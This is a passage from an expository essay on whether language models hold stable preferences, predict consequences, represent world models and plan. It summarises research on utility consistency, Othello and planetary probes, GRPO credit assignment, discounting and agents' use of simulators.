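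These results are evidence against treating a model's utilities as fixed numbers. They don't show that the model has no values, because it may be adapting to a prediction of what the user wants to write. A person would probably also defend different views in a school essay and on Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects.

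A harder test is whether a model will do better work to bring about an outcome that it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of choices that the fitting hadn't used. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which was which:

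| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could notice. This may be because post-training teaches models to work equally well for every acceptable cause, as a surgeon should operate equally carefully on patients they like and dislike. Even if so, the utilities from the questionnaire don't control this kind of behaviour.

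How researchers measure preferences also seems to matter. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimated preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

The best evidence that a network contains a utility mechanism comes from altering its internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that predicts which tasks they will choose. The paper argues that this direction represents an evaluation, partly because pushing the activity along it changes the choices. It also reports that the sign flips when the model plays an evil character. Part of the network may well act as a utility function, but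 which outcomes it ranks highly depends on the character set by the prompt. An animal's utility also changes, for instance when it runs short of salt, but rarely as much as a model's, since a single sentence in the prompt can reverse most of the model's preferences.

Some developers use a language model to supply the utility function for a different program, such as a shopping assistant that asks the model how much its user would pay for things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that a person would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would pay $4 to swap the pen for the mug. The answers were so inconsistent that Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. The estimates describe someone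 else's preferences, not the model's own, but their inconsistency is a problem for any agent that relies on them to decide what to buy.

### Can a language model predict what will happen?

Sutton told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. That is true when the model is writing its own part of a conversation, but a lot of text also records consequences. In a log of computer work, for example, the computer's output follows each command. A model trained on the log learns a policy by learning to predict the commands, and an environment model by learning to predict the outputs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* makes this point about recordings of interaction in general, and concludes that next-token prediction can teach both without separate networks or objectives.

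Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested the prediction of consequences directly. They gave models the history of a text-based game or website and the next action, such as opening a drawer, and asked for the exact text that would come back:

| | Household tasks | Science tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 57% |
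| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on recorded interactions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79% |

The test marks a correct prediction wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer, which probably explains part of the improvement from three examples. Claude could still clearly predict many consequences without any training on these environments. The much smaller Qwen model did better after training on 40,000 recorded attempts in each game and 70,000 in the shop. Sutton would be right to say that general text hadn't taught Claude everything it needed, but the remedy was more of the same kind of learning, next-token prediction, on text that recorded consequences.

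Errors also build up when one prediction feeds into the next. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks in an environment simulated by the trained Qwen model, then repeated the same actions in the real one. On household tasks, the repeated actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. The figure was 91% for science tasks and 67% for the online shop, where search results are hard to predict.

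### What do the networks represent?

A model could predict well by using many separate rules of thumb, so researchers also look for a representation of the world inside the network. They often use a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a fact from the network's activity. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Researchers never gave it the board, but probes could recover the position of the pieces. When researchers changed the activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position, so its predictions depended on the representation.

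*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether language models have a model of the environment. Researchers have found geographical coordinates and game positions in language models, but the models also fail to keep track of changing situations and are fragile when the structure of a problem changes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use a world model when they learn a new task. For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a small sample of labelled games. If the network relies on board positions, it should give the same label to games that have reached the same position, and often give different labels to games that have reached different ones. Each requirement was scored on a scale where 0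 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. A network without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't made the network rely more on the board.

The networks seemed to group positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, they often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This closely matches what Brodu's theory of decisional states would predict. A network that only has to predict legal moves can ignore any difference between positions that doesn't affect those moves.

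Their second example was planetary motion. A network trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. The formulas that best fitted them were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that part of the failure came from the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, gave the network ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training to make it more robust. They also varied how many past positions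 the network could see:

- With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the gravitational force less well. The network was apparently fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continuing it.
- With only two past positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, as one would expect if the network had found something like Newton's law.

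The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a small error in one position matters less when there are 99 others. Its world model was good for its task but would fail if a second star passed through the solar system. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model of the underlying forces could handle such situations.

These small networks were trained only on games or orbits, so the results don't show how much physics a large language model has learned. They do show why asking whether a system has a world model isn't useful without listing the changes that the world model should handle. The theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't settle whether language models have one either, because it guarantees accurate information only for agents that reliably achieve long sequences of goals.

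### Learning from four answers without a critic

A critic for a language model is often a second network of about the same size, which estimates the final score after each token. *Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. Suppose the task is a maths problem, and a correct answer scores 1:

1. The network writes four answers to the same problem. Only the third is correct, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.
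2. The training program calculates the average reward, which is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which is 0.43.
3. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58.
4. It adjusts the network to make every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, within a limit on how much the probabilities may change at once.

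The average of 0.25 serves the same purpose as a critic's output: it roughly estimates the strategic value of the starting point, given how the network currently answers. The training program discards it after use. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO assigns credit crudely. If a correct answer includes a mistake that the network later corrected, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the answer. A good critic could give the mistake a negative TD error. The method still works because, on average over many problems, useful steps appear more often in correct answers, but it needs many complete attempts.

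A network may learn to estimate its chances of success even when nobody trains a critic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were fairly good, though less reliable on new kinds of question. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct while a model was still reasoning. Stopping when a probe predicted with high confidence that the answer was correct reduced token use by 24% without making the answers worse. The network therefore contained information that the model wasn't fully using to decide when to stop.

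Mazeika and colleagues looked for strategic value in the models' stated preferences. They described 20 small worlds, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. One start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and the other a 20% chance. If a model values the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0, and cares about the starts only as a means to the endings, it should value the starts at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models relied on what they had learned about real causes and effects.

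Their results on delayed money fit the usual definition of strategic value less well. GPT-4o's choices followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + n/2 when it is n months away. It will prefer $1,400 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth $187 and $143. But a year later, when the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,400 is a month away, it will prefer the $1,000, because the $1,400 is worth only $933. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ never reverses a choice like this just because time has passed, which is one reason the Bellman equation uses a fixed factor. People often discount hyperbolically too, so GPT-4o may have picked up the pattern from human writing.

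### From tokens to actions

The network gives every possible next token a score, and the surrounding program usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule and draws a token from them. Like an actor's preferences in an actor-critic method, the scores come from training and don't estimate how good anything is.

Choosing a token is different from choosing an action. A command to delete a file may take a dozen tokens, and nothing happens to the file until the program around the model runs the command. That program can require the user's permission first, or block the command. Much of an agent's action selection is therefore done by ordinary code, which an engineer can read and change.

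The network can also choose a word before writing the text that leads up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

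This shows that a network that produces one token at a time can still choose an ending in advance and write towards it. It doesn't show that the model compared the long-run value of the two endings, as a planner would. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the rabbit example shows that this kind of planning exists but not how common it is.

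More deliberate planning usually happens in the text, where an agent can write out several options and think about each one. It could also test them in a simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents choose at each turn whether to act in the real environment or try an action in a simulator first. For games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

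Most of the models, except the GPT-5 models, did slightly worse on these tasks with the simulator than without it. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Others misread its predictions or went ahead with their original plan regardless. Telling agents to simulate every action didn't reliably help either. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to simulate and how to use the result. This is again the problem of choosing computations, which an accurate model of the environment doesn't solve.

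Some of the agents' reluctance may have been sensible, because each simulation used up one of a limited number of turns. The models were also older than the best ones available in late 2026. Simulation can help if an agent uses it at the right moment. Li and colleagues improved agents' results by checking high-stakes actions in a world model before carrying them out. For now, a developer might do better to write a rule for when to simulate than to let the agent decide.
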